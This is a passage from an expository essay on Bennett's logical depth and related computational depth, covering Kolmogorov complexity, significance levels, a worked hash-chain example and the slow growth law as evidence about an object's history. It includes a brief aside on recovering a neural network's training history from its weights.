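# Logical depth and computational depth as measures of history that is hard to recover

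## Programs, shortest descriptions and the traces a computation leaves

Logical depth measures how many steps a computation needs to produce an object from a short description of it. In *Complexity in the Universe*, Charles Bennett recommends it as a measure of the kind of organisation found in organisms, books and fossils but not in crystals or sequences of coin tosses. Later authors restated the idea as computational depth, which compares the lengths of two descriptions instead of counting steps. Both notions belong to algorithmic information theory, a branch of computer science that Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin started independently between 1964 and 1966. The theory measures the information in a single object by the length of the programs that produce it, regardless of how probable the object was.

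Depth is a property of strings of 0s and 1s, and a text, a genome or a photograph can be encoded as such a string. Depth seems to bear on the past, because a deep string is evidence that a great deal of computing went into it. Whether that makes the past easier or harder to recover is not obvious, and the answer depends on distinctions that people often blur when they talk about "complexity".

### Universal computers and K(x)

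A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, has a tape of cells, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a finite list of rules. A universal machine takes the rules of any other Turing machine as part of its input and imitates that machine. A laptop does this when it runs an emulator of an old games console, if one ignores the laptop's finite memory. Python and Lisp are also universal, and so are Conway's Game of Life and Minecraft, according to Bédard (2025) in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*.

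A program for a string x is any input that makes a fixed universal machine U print x and halt. Such a program also describes x. For example, "Print 01 a million times" describes a two-million-bit string in 24 characters. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program for x.

Bédard's example is a message consisting of the first ten billion decimal digits of pi. A sender who codes the digits one by one, at 4 bits each, transmits 40 billion bits. If the receiver has a computer, the sender can instead transmit the formula 4(1 − 1/3 + 1/5 − ...) and the number of digits wanted. Running time does not count toward the length of this description. The series gains about one correct digit for every tenfold increase in the number of terms, so ten billion digits would take roughly 10 to the power of ten billion terms. Faster formulas exist, and programs that use them are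 not much longer, but K would be about as small if nobody had found them.

K depends on the choice of U, but changing machines shifts it by at most a constant. Let V be another machine, let v be a program that makes U imitate V, and let q be the shortest program for x on V. Then v followed by q is a program for x on U, so K on U exceeds K on V by at most the length of v, which is the same for every x. Swapping the machines gives the bound in the other direction. For simple machines, Bennett says the constant is typically a few thousand bits, which makes K almost meaningless for a 50-bit string but fairly reliable for a million-bit one. After his talk, a member of the audience asked about an operating system that prints the human genome whenever someone presses "H". Bennett replied that nobody could fairly call such a machine simple, and that even if it were made the standard, K would shift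 by no more than the information content of the genome, which is large but still a constant.

A machine that reads a binary program from a tape has to know where the program ends, and using a blank cell to mark the end adds a third symbol to 0 and 1. Leonid Levin and Chaitin solved this problem in the 1970s by allowing only self-delimiting programs, whose last bit the machine can detect from the program itself. No such program is the beginning of another. The codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111 have the same property, so the stream 0111010110 can be split only into 0, 111, 0, 10 and 110.

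Requiring programs to be self-delimiting makes them only slightly longer. A print program, which holds x verbatim and copies it out, must also include the length of x in self-delimiting form. For a million-bit string, that adds about 40 bits, plus a fixed number for the copying instructions. K here always means the self-delimiting version. Many authors write C for the version without the requirement, and the difference between the two is at most logarithmic in the string's length.

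### Free information, time limits and random programs

The conditional complexity K(x|y) is the length of the shortest program that prints x when the machine can read y from a second tape. If y is x written backwards, K(x|y) is a small constant however long x is. Shen (2015) describes K(x|y) in *Around Kolmogorov complexity* as the length of the shortest message that conveys x to a friend who already has y. The friend can always ignore y, so K(x|y) is at most K(x) plus a constant.

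By the chain rule, the complexity of a pair (x, y) equals the ordinary complexity K(x) plus the conditional complexity K(y|x), up to a logarithmic term. The sum is an upper bound because a program for x followed by a program that turns x into y yields the pair. To show that it is also a lower bound, suppose the pair has complexity m. Given x and m, one can list every string y′ for which (x, y′) has complexity at most m, and identify y by its position in the list. If the list is short, that position takes few bits, so K(y|x) is small. If the list is long, K(x) is small, because only about 2^m pairs have complexity at most m and so few strings x can have such a long list. Producing the list requires running all programs of up to m bits and waiting for their output, so the proof does not carry over when running time is limited.

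The time-bounded complexity K^t(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints x within t steps. For a million zeros, K^t is tiny once t is large enough for a loop to run a million times. For a million binary digits of pi, as far as anyone knows, K^t stays near a million while t allows little more than copying, and it drops to at most a few thousand bits once t is large enough to compute the digits. Changing the machine affects K^t more than K, because it alters the running time as well as the program's length. In Bennett's illustration, one machine needs t² + 4t + 23 steps to do what another does in t, and results about running time usually hold only up to a polynomial of this sort.

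One can also feed the machine random bits instead of looking for the shortest program. Bennett pictures a monkey typing at a keyboard with two keys. The algorithmic probability P(x) is the chance that the machine, run on what the monkey types, prints x and halts. The monkey types any particular 10-bit program with probability 1/1024, and P(x) is the sum of 2^(−length) over all programs for x. The sum over all outputs stays below 1 only because no self-delimiting program is the beginning of another. Bédard shows that with ordinary programs the sum is infinite even for a single x, a problem that Solomonoff's original idea ran into.

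The shortest program for x contributes 2^(−K(x)) to P(x). By Levin's coding theorem, P(x) is at most a constant times this contribution, so K(x) equals −log₂ P(x) up to an additive constant. A string with an enormous number of longish programs therefore always has a short one. Nobody knows whether this also holds when every program must finish within t steps, which *On Logical Depth and the Running Time of Shortest Programs* (Antunes, Souto and Vitányi, 2013) calls a major open problem.

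### Most strings are incompressible, and no program computes K

There are 2^n strings of length n, but only 1 + 2 + 4 + ... + 2^(n−c−1) programs shorter than n − c bits, which is less than 2^(n−c). Each program prints at most one string, so fewer than one string in 2^c has a program more than c bits shorter than itself. For c = 20, that is fewer than one in a million. Nearly all strings are therefore incompressible, meaning that they have no program much shorter than themselves. Shen asks his readers why they would not buy software that claims to compress every sufficiently long file to 90% of its size. The claim must be false, because there are too few short files for each long file to have its own compressed version.

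No program can compute K(x) for every string x. Running all programs, shortest first, until one prints x does not work, because some of them never halt and there is no general way to identify those. To see that no other method works either, suppose a program M computed K. One could then write a program that goes through all strings in order, applies M to each, and prints the first string whose complexity exceeds some number B. If M and the surrounding instructions take 10,000 bits, and B is 20,000, which takes about 30 more bits to write into the program, then the whole program is about 10,030 bits long. But it prints a string that no program of 20,000 bits or fewer can print, so M cannot exist.

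Upper bounds on K(x) can be computed. One method is to run every program up to the length of the print program for n steps each, record the length of the shortest one that has printed x, and repeat with a larger n. The recorded length never rises, and after some finite n it equals K(x), but in general we can't tell when that has happened because a shorter program may still be running. The size of a zip file of x plus the size of the decompressor gives a cruder upper bound.

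Chaitin proved that for any formal theory whose theorems are all true, there is a constant c such that the theory proves no statement of the form "the complexity of x exceeds n" with n greater than c. Shen's rough estimate is that c is at most 100,000 for most natural choices. The string produced by a million coin tosses almost certainly has complexity above 100,000 bits, yet neither formal arithmetic nor set theory can prove this of that string. Bennett concludes that one can prove a string nonrandom by exhibiting a small program for it, but that a string that looks random might always be the output of a small program that runs for an extremely long time before it halts.

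### Three strings of a million bits

Take a million zeros, a million coin tosses and the first million binary digits of pi.

| String | K(x), roughly | What a program of about that length does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All zeros | Tens or hundreds of bits | Runs a loop that prints 0 |
| Coin tosses | A million bits (almost certainly) | Copies out the string it contains |
| Digits of pi | A few thousand bits at most | Computes pi to the required precision |

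K puts pi next to the zeros and far from the coin tosses. A statistical test would do the reverse, because the digits of pi occur with the frequencies one expects of chance, and an ordinary compressor gains nothing on them. Neither grouping has anything to do with work. The zeros and the coin tosses lie at opposite ends of the scale of K, and both come out of a fast program of nearly minimal length. Pi takes real arithmetic, as far as anyone knows. Bennett suggests that a stretch of its digits might be deep and adds that nobody has proved it. (Modern methods compute a million digits in seconds, so "deep" would be relative to the time it takes to copy them.)

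Bennett concludes that K is best thought of as a measure of randomness. He argues that in a genome it mainly reflects what viability does not determine, such as noncoding DNA and the differences of several per cent between proteins that apparently do the same job in different species. These are accidents that evolution preserved, and they could just as well have turned out differently. The long process of selection that made the organism work adds very little to K.

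### Making an object, and tracing it back

K is therefore unsuitable for measuring work. But a measure of work does not necessarily measure how recoverable a past is, and people often confuse three questions here.

Logical depth measures how long an object takes to produce from a short description. Bennett informally described it as "the plausible number of computational steps in an object's causal history". The formal measure ranges over all the programs that could have produced the object, regardless of which one did, so it does not record the object's actual history.

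If h is a full record of an object's history and x is the object itself, the lost information is K(h|x), the number of bits still needed to reconstruct h from x. For example, if someone overwrites a diary file with zeros, everything in the diary except perhaps its length is lost, and no amount of computing on the zeros will recover the text.

How hard it is to extract the part that the object does determine depends on the time limit. Someone with only t steps needs K^t(h|x) bits of help to produce h, and the excess over K(h|x) is the hidden information.

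How long a computation takes, whether its output determines its history, and how hard that history is to recover can vary independently. A record of coin tosses takes one pass to write, determines the whole sequence of tosses, and can be read by anyone. The digits of pi take longer to compute, but they are the same whichever formula the programmer used, so nobody can tell from them which formula it was. The product of two thousand-bit primes takes a tiny fraction of a second to compute and completely determines both primes, but nobody has published a method by which an ordinary computer could find them in a reasonable time.

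### The vocabulary of training

The same notation applies to trained neural networks. A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable numerical parameters, called weights. Training starts from random-looking weights and changes them in many small steps, each meant to reduce the network's errors on some examples, called the training data. The random seed is a short number from which the software generates its supposedly random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the data. A training log is any record that developers keep of the run, such as the code, the seed, the order of the data, or checkpoints, which are copies of the training state saved at intermediate steps. If x is the final weights and h is the course of the training, K(h|x) measures how much information is needed to reconstruct the run from the weights, and K(h|x, y) measures how much is still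 needed given a log y as well. If y contains the code, the data and the seed, and the arithmetic repeats exactly, then K(h|x, y) is close to zero, though the obvious way to recover h is to run the whole training again.

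## How Bennett defined logical depth

K is high for a gas and low for a perfect crystal, but Bennett wanted a measure that is low for both. In *Logical Depth and Physical Complexity* (1988), he listed gases and crystals, along with random sequences and sequences of zeros, as intuitively trivial objects. He distinguished these from the human body and the digits of pi, which "contain internal evidence of a nontrivial causal history".

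The idea of logical depth first appeared in print in 1977, when Chaitin presented it with Bennett's permission. In the passage quoted in *Kolmogorov's Last Discovery* (Semenov, Shen and Vereshchagin, 2023), Chaitin calls a structure deep if it is "superficially random but subtly redundant", and gives the sequence of bases in a DNA molecule as an example. Kolmogorov had come close to the idea in 1965, when he remarked that an object might have a very short program but take an unrealistically long computation to reconstruct from it. He announced a study of how program length depends on the time allowed, but never published one. Semenov and colleagues suggest this may be because running times change with the machine, or because questions about time-bounded complexity soon turn into P versus NP, the unsolved question of whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to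 solve. Bennett's definitions had to deal with both kinds of difficulty.

Bennett's premise, stated in his 2012 blog post *What increases when a self organizing system organizes itself*, is that an object's shortest program represents its most plausible explanation. A longer program assumes more. For example, if a program stores a million digits of pi verbatim, their agreement with pi is a coincidence, which is not the case if the program computes them. Under this premise, the running time of the shortest program can stand in for the length of the object's history.

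### From the shortest program to a tolerance of b bits

Bennett first tried the simplest definition, in which the depth of x is the running time of its shortest program. Semenov and colleagues quote this attempt and his reason for dropping it. Suppose that a million-bit string x has a print program of 1,000,040 bits, which finishes in about a million steps, and another program of 1,000,035 bits, which runs for 10^15 steps. The depth of x is then 10^15. If we flip one bit of x, or move to a machine on which the slow program needs ten more bits, the print program may become the shortest, and the depth drops to about a million. A five-bit saving could also be luck, since the counting argument allows up to one string in every few dozen to have such a program. An ordinary sequence of coin tosses might therefore count as deep under this definition.

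Bennett's second attempt defines the depth of x at significance level b as the least running time among programs for x that are at most b bits longer than the shortest one. In the example, the print program is five bits longer than the shortest, so the depth is 10^15 at b = 4 and about a million at b = 5 or more.

If x has depth d at significance b, every program that produces x in fewer than d steps is more than b bits longer than it needs to be. The extra bits are ad hoc assumptions, details that the fast program contains and a slower, shorter program computes. For b = 5 the assumptions amount to a minor coincidence, and for b = 500 to correctly guessing 500 coin tosses in a row.

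Raising b admits more programs, so depth can only fall or stay the same as b grows. It reaches its floor when b is roughly the length of x minus K(x), which is large enough to admit the print program. Antunes and colleagues note that from there on, the depth of an n-bit string is on the order of n log n steps, the time needed to copy it out. A string's depth is therefore a function of b that falls from the running time of the fastest shortest program, at b = 0, to the copying time.

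### The share that fast programs contribute

Bennett's preferred version counts every program for x, weighted by the probability of generating that program from random bits. Let P_t(x) be the probability that the machine, fed random bits, prints x and halts within t steps. As t grows, P_t(x) rises towards P(x), the ordinary algorithmic probability of x. Bennett calls x "t deep with b bits confidence" if P_t(x)/P(x) is less than 2^(−b).

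Suppose P(x) is 2^(−3000), and computations that finish within 10^12 steps contribute less than 2^(−3100) to it. If the monkey has produced x, the probability that it did so within 10^12 steps is then less than 1 in 2^100. Bennett treats this as a statistical test of the null hypothesis that x came from a quick process, which one can reject as less likely than b consecutive tails from a fair coin. He grants that b "may seem a nuisance", but it is needed because any output has many possible programs, so the output alone can never make its origin certain.

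Bennett's test assumes, without proof, that the computations that produce x are a fair sample of all the causal processes by which x could have arisen. Each computation is weighted by the probability of typing its program at random. Someone who knows more about how x came about, or who thinks nature favours processes other than those with short programs, need not accept the resulting probabilities.

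After Bennett's talk, William Wootters asked why he used monkeys instead of the shortest program. Bennett replied that the choice changes K by only a constant, but that the other programs matter for depth because they determine the significance. He added that there might be "deterministically deep but probabilistically shallow" objects, which have a high chance of arising quickly but no single program that is both small and fast. Nobody has proved that such objects exist.

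### Close to K(x), or merely incompressible

Such objects would be possible because a program can be hard to compress and still be much longer than the shortest program for its output. For example, a program could skip over the next 1,000 bits, which are set by coin tosses, and then print a million zeros. It would be about 1,000 bits longer than the shortest program for the zeros, but the coin tosses would prevent anyone from compressing it by much. A program p is called b-incompressible if it is at most b bits longer than K(p), the length of the shortest program that prints p itself.

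Requiring a program to be at most b bits longer than K(x) is stricter than requiring it to be b-incompressible. If p prints x, then the shortest program for p, followed by a fixed instruction to run the result, also prints x, so K(x) is at most K(p) plus a constant. Any program for x within b bits of K(x) is therefore b-incompressible, up to that constant. The zeros example shows that the converse is false.

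This makes no difference to the depth of the zeros, which have a short fast program anyway. It would matter for a string that random bits help to compute quickly. Suppose that some x has a quick program that needs 1,000 random bits, that almost any 1,000 bits will do, and that any program without them takes a very long time. Each quick program, with its random bits included, is then about 1,000 bits longer than the shortest program for x, so at b = 500 none of them counts if the standard is K(x). But each is incompressible, and there are nearly 2^1000 of them, so together they contribute about as much probability as a single program 1,000 bits shorter. The most plausible origin of x is then a quick process that uses random bits, which fits Bennett's preference for probability.

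Even specialists switch between the two conditions. The abstract of an early draft of *On the Logical Depth Function and the Running Time of Shortest Programs* (Antunes, Souto and colleagues, 2013) describes depth in terms of programs of length K(x) + b, but the paper's formal definition uses b-incompressible programs.

The published paper, Antunes, Souto and Vitányi (2017), *On the rate of decrease in logical depth*, relates the b-incompressible version to the probability version. The theorem has two halves:

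- If the programs that print x within d steps contribute at least 2^(−b) of P(x), then at least one of them is b-incompressible, up to a constant.
- If some b-incompressible program prints x within d steps, then the programs that do so contribute at least 2^(−b−K(b)−c) of P(x), for a constant c.

The term K(b) is small. For b = 1,000 it is at most about 20 bits plus a constant.

For the first half, suppose that the fast programs make up a share 2^(−b) of P(x) and that one can compress each of them by c bits. Adding a fixed instruction to unpack and run it turns each compressed version into another, perhaps slower, program for x. The monkey types this program about 2^c times as often as the original. Together, the compressed versions would make up about 2^(c−b) of P(x). No share can exceed 1, so c cannot exceed b by more than a constant.

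For the second half, suppose the fast programs make up less than 2^(−B) of P(x). Then one can build a code that shortens each of them by B bits. The construction runs all programs side by side, and whenever one prints x and halts, it reserves a codeword B bits shorter than the program. It stops reserving codewords for x when their total weight would exceed P(x). The fast programs halt first, and their total weight is small enough that they all receive codewords before this limit is reached. The weights for all outputs together stay below 1, so such a code exists. Anyone who knows B can rebuild the code, so every fast program is compressible by about B bits, less the K(B) bits needed to state B. Therefore, if one of the fast programs is b-incompressible, B can exceed b by little more than K(b).

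So the probability version and the b-incompressible version agree closely. Depth measured by closeness to K(x) is at least as great as either, up to small changes in b. In his reply to Wootters, Bennett left open whether it can be much greater. Below, depth at significance b again means the least running time among programs for x whose length is within b bits of K(x). The other versions give essentially the same result for every string discussed.

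### What one more bit can do

A difference of a few bits can change the depth enormously, even though Bennett introduced b to prevent this. Antunes and colleagues prove in the published paper that for any computable function, however fast it grows, there are strings of some length n for which raising b by 1 lowers the depth by more steps than the function's value at n. They state this for b-incompressible programs, but the argument is easiest to follow with programs whose length is within b bits of K(x).

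Let φ(n) be the greatest depth at b = 0 of any n-bit string. If a computable function bounded φ, we could use it to decide when to stop the search that yields upper bounds on K(x), and K would be computable. K is not computable, so no computable function bounds φ.

As b increases, the deepest n-bit string loses depth, falling from φ(n) to about n log n once b is large enough to admit the print program. This takes at most about n one-bit increases, so at least one of them must account for roughly 1/n of the total fall or more. No computable function bounds φ(n)/n, so no computable function bounds the largest single drop either.

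The fall has an upper limit. The Busy Beaver function BB(n) is the longest time that any halting program of at most n bits runs. The shortest program for an n-bit string has at most n bits plus a logarithmic term, so the string's depth is at most BB of that sum. BB grows faster than any computable function, so the limit is no practical help.

The tolerance b is still useful despite the theorem. At b = 0, if a string's print program is nearly minimal, as it is for almost every sequence of coin tosses, allowing a few more bits can sharply reduce the string's depth. At b = 1,000, a small change to the string or the machine matters only if the string's depth happens to drop sharply near that value of b. But nobody can work out in advance where these drops occur, so a single pair of numbers, such as "depth 10^12 at significance 1,000", is less informative than it looks. A claim of depth is more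 trustworthy if the depth is still high when b is considerably larger.

### Zeros, coin tosses and pi

A million zeros and a million coin tosses both have fast programs of nearly minimal length, so both are shallow. For the zeros, a tolerance of about a hundred bits is enough, because the whole program is a loop no longer than that. The probability P(x) that a random program outputs the string is high for the zeros, and short, fast programs contribute much of it.

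For the coin tosses, P(x) is tiny, and print programs contribute a significant fraction of it. A tolerance of a few dozen bits is enough to admit the print program. Some tolerance is needed because at b = 0 the string's depth would depend on whether some slow program happened to be a bit or two shorter than the print program.

Bennett thinks the second million digits of pi might be deep. A small program can print them by computing pi and discarding the first million digits. Proving that the string is deep would require showing that no small program prints it much faster, including programs based on formulas nobody has discovered. Mathematicians have few methods for proving that a natural problem needs a lot of time, and none that settles this case.

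Pi may also be a weaker candidate for depth than Bennett's examples suggest. The best known algorithms compute its first n digits in time only slightly more than proportional to n, so the second million digits could be at most somewhat deeper than a million coin tosses, and a change of machine might hide the difference. A million digits starting at the 10^15th place would be a better candidate, because every known method takes at least about 10^15 steps to reach them, while copying them out takes roughly a million. No one has proved that these digits lack a shortcut, either.

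Semenov and colleagues recall an older example of the same kind, which the computer scientist Leonard Adleman gave in 1979. The phrase "the largest prime factor of 2^136 + 1" is a very short description of a number, but finding the number from it requires factoring a 41-digit integer. That took a lot of work in 1979. An ordinary laptop now does it in well under a minute because hardware and factoring methods have improved. Depth counts steps, so faster hardware doesn't affect it, but a method that takes fewer steps shows that the number was never as deep as it had seemed.

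### Strings that are provably deep

One can prove, without unproven assumptions, that deep strings exist if one accepts an artificial example. The proof defines a string as the first one that no short, fast program prints.

Semenov and colleagues give a simple construction of a deep string. Pick any computable time limit t(n), such as 2^n, and let x be the first n-bit string, in alphabetical order, that no program shorter than n bits prints within t(n) steps. Such a string exists by the counting argument. One can find x by simulating all the programs shorter than n bits for t(n) steps each and crossing off what they print. This search takes a very long time, but a program for it needs only a fixed number of bits plus about log n bits to specify n. K(x) is therefore small, while every program that prints x within the limit has at least n bits. So the depth of x exceeds t(n) at every significance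 level up to about n − log n − c, where c is a constant.

Bennett constructs a deep string by searching for the first N-bit string x whose algorithmic probability, counting only computations of fewer than 2^N steps, is less than 2^(−N/2). Such a string must exist, because otherwise the probabilities of all N-bit strings would add up to at least 2^(N/2), and they cannot exceed 1 in total. The search program takes about log N + c bits, where c is the length of its fixed instructions, so P(x), the algorithmic probability with no time limit, is at least 2^(−log N − c). Computations of fewer than 2^N steps therefore contribute less than a fraction 2^(−(N/2 − log N − c)) of P(x), which makes x 2^N deep with about N/2 − log N − c bits of confidence.

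For example, if N = 10,000 and c = 3,000, then log N is about 13, and the string is 2^10000 steps deep with nearly 2,000 bits of confidence. If N is only a few thousand, subtracting c leaves no confidence, so Bennett asks for longer strings.

This string can't be computed in practice, because a computation of 2^N steps can read up to 2^N typed bits and the search must therefore go through roughly 2^(2^N) possibilities. Bennett calls actual execution "utterly nonphysical". The construction proves that deep strings exist, but it doesn't show whether organisms or books are deep.

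### No program computes depth, and the machine matters

Depth is uncomputable for much the same reason as K. If we knew K(x), we could find the depth of x at significance b by running all programs of up to K(x) + b bits in parallel until one prints x, but K(x) is uncomputable. Conversely, if we could compute depth at b = 0, we could compute K by the method in the argument about φ.

Estimates of K can only fall as one finds new programs, but estimates of depth can rise or fall. Someone who has never heard of pi and receives a million of its digits would take them for coin tosses and judge them shallow. If she discovers the formula, her estimate of K drops sharply, the program that simply prints the digits no longer counts as nearly minimal, and her estimate of the depth rises to the time her formula takes. If she then finds a faster formula of similar length, her estimate of the depth falls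 again. Bennett thinks science is necessarily open-ended in this way, with some phenomena at any time looking more random and less deep than they are.

Bennett does not regard it as an obstacle in theoretical work, where one starts from a known cause and asks how deep its typical effects are. An upper bound is then usually available, because one can simulate the cause in t steps, and the slow growth law makes a result much deeper than t unlikely. A lower bound is harder, because one has to exclude every equally simple cause that might have produced the same effect more quickly.

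Like K^t, depth depends on the machine more than K does. For Turing machines with several tapes the difference can be small. A machine with two work tapes can imitate n steps of one with many in about n log n steps, as Antunes and colleagues note in their 2013 paper. The difference can be larger for simpler machines. Bennett says depth is machine-independent only up to a polynomial in the time, and up to a constant plus a term of order log b in the significance. One can safely distinguish a million steps from 2^1000 steps without naming the machine, but distinguishing n log n from n² requires using one fixed machine throughout.

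An object's logical depth also depends on whether the machine used to define it can run processes in parallel. When Seth Lloyd asked whether a beer-can pull tab is as complex as the civilization that produced it, Bennett replied in part that the answer depends on whether depth is defined with a purely serial machine or with one that can simulate many simultaneous processes without slowing down.

### A hash chain with numbers

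A hash function can illustrate the trade between length and time. It scrambles its input into an output of fixed length, say 256 bits, and is designed to be unpredictable without running it. Suppose a program pads a random 128-bit seed to 256 bits and applies the hash function to it, then to the result, and so on, 10^12 times. If the program prints the current 256-bit state after every 2.5 × 10^8 applications, it produces 4,000 blocks, or 1,024,000 bits.

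A processor core that applies the hash function ten million times a second takes about 28 hours to compute the whole chain, or about 25 seconds per block. The program consists of the seed, the hash function's code and a loop, perhaps a few thousand bits in total. Its output is a million bits that look random.

Assume that the hash has no shortcut, so the only way to obtain a later state is to apply the function step by step from an earlier one, and for anyone who hasn't done so, a state is as hard to describe as 256 fresh coin tosses. A longer program could then be faster by storing some of the blocks. If it holds the first k blocks verbatim and continues the chain from the last of them, it grows by 256k bits (less the 128 bits of the seed, which it no longer needs) and skips k stretches of 2.5 × 10^8 applications. It therefore takes 10^12 × (1 − k/4000) applications, and each 256-bit block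 it stores saves 25 seconds.

To halve the time, the program has to store 2,000 blocks, which takes about 512,000 bits. At a significance of 500,000 bits, the string is still more than 5 × 10^11 hash applications deep. Its depth falls steadily as the significance increases, reaching zero hash applications with the print program, which stores all 4,000 blocks.

The same stored bits save more time on a parallel machine. Given the seed and three evenly spaced blocks, four processors can each compute a quarter of the chain, so 768 extra bits cut the running time to a quarter. With 99 stored blocks, or about 25,000 bits, and 100 processors, the time falls to a hundredth. The total number of applications hardly changes.

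A second program runs the same chain from the same seed but prints nothing until the end, when it expands the final state into a million bits by hashing it together with each of the numbers 1 to 4,000. Its output is as long as the sampled string, looks just as random, and also takes 28 hours to make. But a faster program that stores only the final state can produce the same output with 4,000 applications of the hash, in less than a thousandth of a second.

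The fast program contains 256 bits where the slow one contains a 128-bit seed and an instruction to repeat the hash 10^12 times. If that instruction takes 20 bits, the fast program is 256 − 148 = 108 bits longer. Raising the tolerance b from 107 to 108 bits therefore reduces the string's depth from 10^12 hash applications to 4,000, a factor of 250 million.

| Extra bits allowed, b | Sampled string: applications needed | String from the final state: applications needed |
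| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 10^12 | 10^12 |
| 1,000 | about 9.99 × 10^11 | 4,000 |
| 512,000 | about 5 × 10^11 | 4,000 |
| 1,024,000 | none (copying only) | none (copying only) |

The 108 bits can be read as odds. There are 2^256 possible states, and running the chain for 10^12 steps from a 128-bit seed can produce at most 2^128 of them, so a state picked at random would be one of these with probability at most 2^(−128). The 20 bits for the loop account for the roughly one million equally simple patterns, including "this hash, 10^12 times", that might have caught our attention. Allowing for them raises the bound to 2^(−108), which is still overwhelming evidence against a random pick.

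The string from the final state provides more fragile evidence than the sampled string, though. On a machine whose repeat instruction takes 130 bits instead of 20, the seed and the loop would take 258 bits, the stored state would be the shorter description, and the string would be shallow. Bennett advised that strings need to be longer than a few thousand bits for depth to be reasonably robust. For the string from the final state, the significance would have to be that large too, and more output won't raise it, because the whole output follows quickly from 256 bits. The sampled string remains deep at a significance of 500,000 bits, and no simple change of machine would change program lengths by anything close to that.

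Both verdicts assume that the hash has no shortcut, which nobody has proved of any hash function. The chain runs for a long time in very little memory, and Bennett points out that it is an open question, known as P versus PSPACE, whether such computations always have a fast equivalent. If the two classes were equal, then for a family of hash functions with states of increasing length N bits, one could compute the state after 2^N steps in time polynomial in N. (A system with N bits of memory must repeat itself within 2^N steps.) Most complexity theorists believe that the classes differ. Many believe the stronger claim that there are generators whose output passes every polynomial-time test of randomness. Bennett notes that if such generators exist, computers with bounded memory can produce exponentially deep outputs.

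## The slow growth law and what a deep object shows about its past

The second law of thermodynamics allows a flask of sterile broth to turn into a bacterial culture, because the culture has less free energy than the broth. In practice this happens only if a bacterium gets in. Bennett attributes this to a separate rule, the slow growth law, under which organised complexity can increase slowly, as it did when life began, but not quickly. One bacterium is nearly as complex as the culture it can quickly produce, so the culture's growth doesn't break the rule.

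Bennett rejects some rival measures of complexity because they violate the slow growth law. One is the mutual information between distant parts of an object, which is the number of bits saved by describing the parts together. Two cells from opposite ends of an animal have a lot of it because they share a genome. But so do two samples of powdered glass from a pane that someone has just smashed with a hammer, because their fracture surfaces fit together. Logical depth provably obeys the law, which is the main reason to treat depth as evidence about the past.

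### A fast process adds little depth

Let q be a program of |q| bits that turns x into y in s steps. Suppose x is shallow, meaning that some b-incompressible program p prints it in d steps. Then, by the deterministic form of the law, y has a program that runs in about d + s steps and is (b + |q| + c)-incompressible, where c is a constant that depends only on the machine. The proof combines p and q into one program and bounds how far it can be compressed.

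1. Build a program that runs p, passes the output x to q, and runs q. It consists of a short fixed instruction r, then p, then q. It prints y in about d + s steps, and the machine can tell where p ends and q begins because both are self-delimiting.
2. Suppose someone can compress rpq by m bits. Then K(rpq) is |r| + |p| + |q| − m.
3. Anyone who has rpq can cut p out of it, and the instructions for doing so have a fixed length. So K(p) is at most |p| + |q| − m, plus a constant.
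4. But p is b-incompressible, so K(p) is at least |p| − b. Together, the two bounds on K(p) give m ≤ b + |q| + c.

The law is more useful for reasoning backward, from an object to what it was made from. Suppose y is 10^15 steps deep at a significance of 2,000 bits, and a 300-bit program made it from x in 10^9 steps. If c is 200, then x must be at least 10^15 − 10^9 steps deep at a significance of 1,500 bits, so x already had almost all of y's depth.

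The loss of |q| bits of significance is unavoidable, because a program can itself be deep. A million-bit program could ignore x and print a deep string stored verbatim in its code. When q is that long, the theorem gives no information about x, and one should count q as part of the input.

The proof works for b-incompressible programs, but it fails if depth counts only programs within b bits of K(y). The output y may need far fewer bits than the input, in which case rpq is much longer than the shortest program for y even though it is incompressible. The law would be false under this stricter standard if Bennett's "deterministically deep but probabilistically shallow" objects exist. Such an object has long, fast, incompressible programs but no short fast one. Each of the long programs is a shallow string, and running it would quickly produce an output that the stricter standard counts as deep.

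### Processes that toss coins

Coin tosses can produce any string, including a deep one, so for random processes the law can only bound the probability that depth grows quickly. Let x again have a b-incompressible program p that runs in d steps, and let coin tosses generate a program q that takes x as its input. The probability that q's output is deeper, at significance b + m, than d plus q's running time (and a little more for passing x to q) is less than 2^(−m+c), where c is a constant.

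To see why, take any lucky q. The combined program rpq prints the output faster than the output's depth allows, so rpq must be compressible by more than b + m bits. The monkey types the compressed version more than 2^(b+m) times as often as rpq itself, so with probability above 2^(b+m−|p|−|q|), leaving out constant factors. Each compressed version also describes p, because one can unpack it and cut p out. The probabilities of all the compressed versions therefore add up to at most about P(p), the algorithmic probability of p, which is at most about 2^(b−|p|) because p is b-incompressible. Dividing by 2^(b+m−|p|) shows that the sum of 2^(−|q|) over all lucky programs, which is the probability of typing one, is at most about 2^(−m).

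With m = 50 + c, the chance of a lucky program is below one in 10^15. If a process follows e bits of fixed instructions and then uses coin tosses, the bound weakens by a factor of 2^e, which corresponds to the loss of |q| bits in the deterministic case.

### Which histories the test rules out

A photocopier reproduces a book in minutes, and the copy is as deep as the book. The depth of an object is therefore no evidence that this object took long to make. By the slow growth law, if a simple process made it quickly, then the process started from something nearly as deep, and the same goes for whatever produced that. If one follows the chain back to a shallow beginning, and the whole chain has a short description apart from its coin tosses, then it must contain about as many steps as the depth of the final object, except with small probability. The long computation may have taken place several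 copies ago. (In the same way, a neural network's weights could owe their depth to the training data instead of the training.)

Bennett's statistical test, which rejects a quick origin at the 2^(−b) level, supports a statement of this kind. That statement covers every program for x, regardless of which process actually produced x. If a monkey typed out a deep string by luck while someone watched, the observer would know that its history was short, but the string would be just as deep.

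Someone who doesn't accept the monkey's odds can reach the opposite conclusion. In a closed system at thermal equilibrium with N bits of state, every state is about equally likely, so a particular state that contains a fossil arises by random fluctuation about as often as any other. An observer who knew she was looking at such a system should conclude that no animal left the fossil, however deep it is. Physicists discuss an extreme case, the Boltzmann brain, which forms by fluctuation with memories of events that never happened. Bennett (2018) treats this as a problem of true and false evidence in *Occam's Razor, Boltzmann's Brain and Wigner's Friend*, a talk that also covers logical depth. Inferring a long history from depth is reasonable in a universe that began in a simple state and hasn't yet reached equilibrium. We take ours to be such a universe, but that is an assumption about the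 world, not something we learn from the object.

### Old rocks, pull tabs and dead bacteria

An old rock contains good evidence of its age, such as the ratio of two isotopes, one of which decays into the other. It is still shallow in Bennett's view if its long history was uneventful enough for a computer to simulate quickly. Radioactive decay follows a simple formula, so calculating the ratio after four billion years takes no longer than calculating it after four years.

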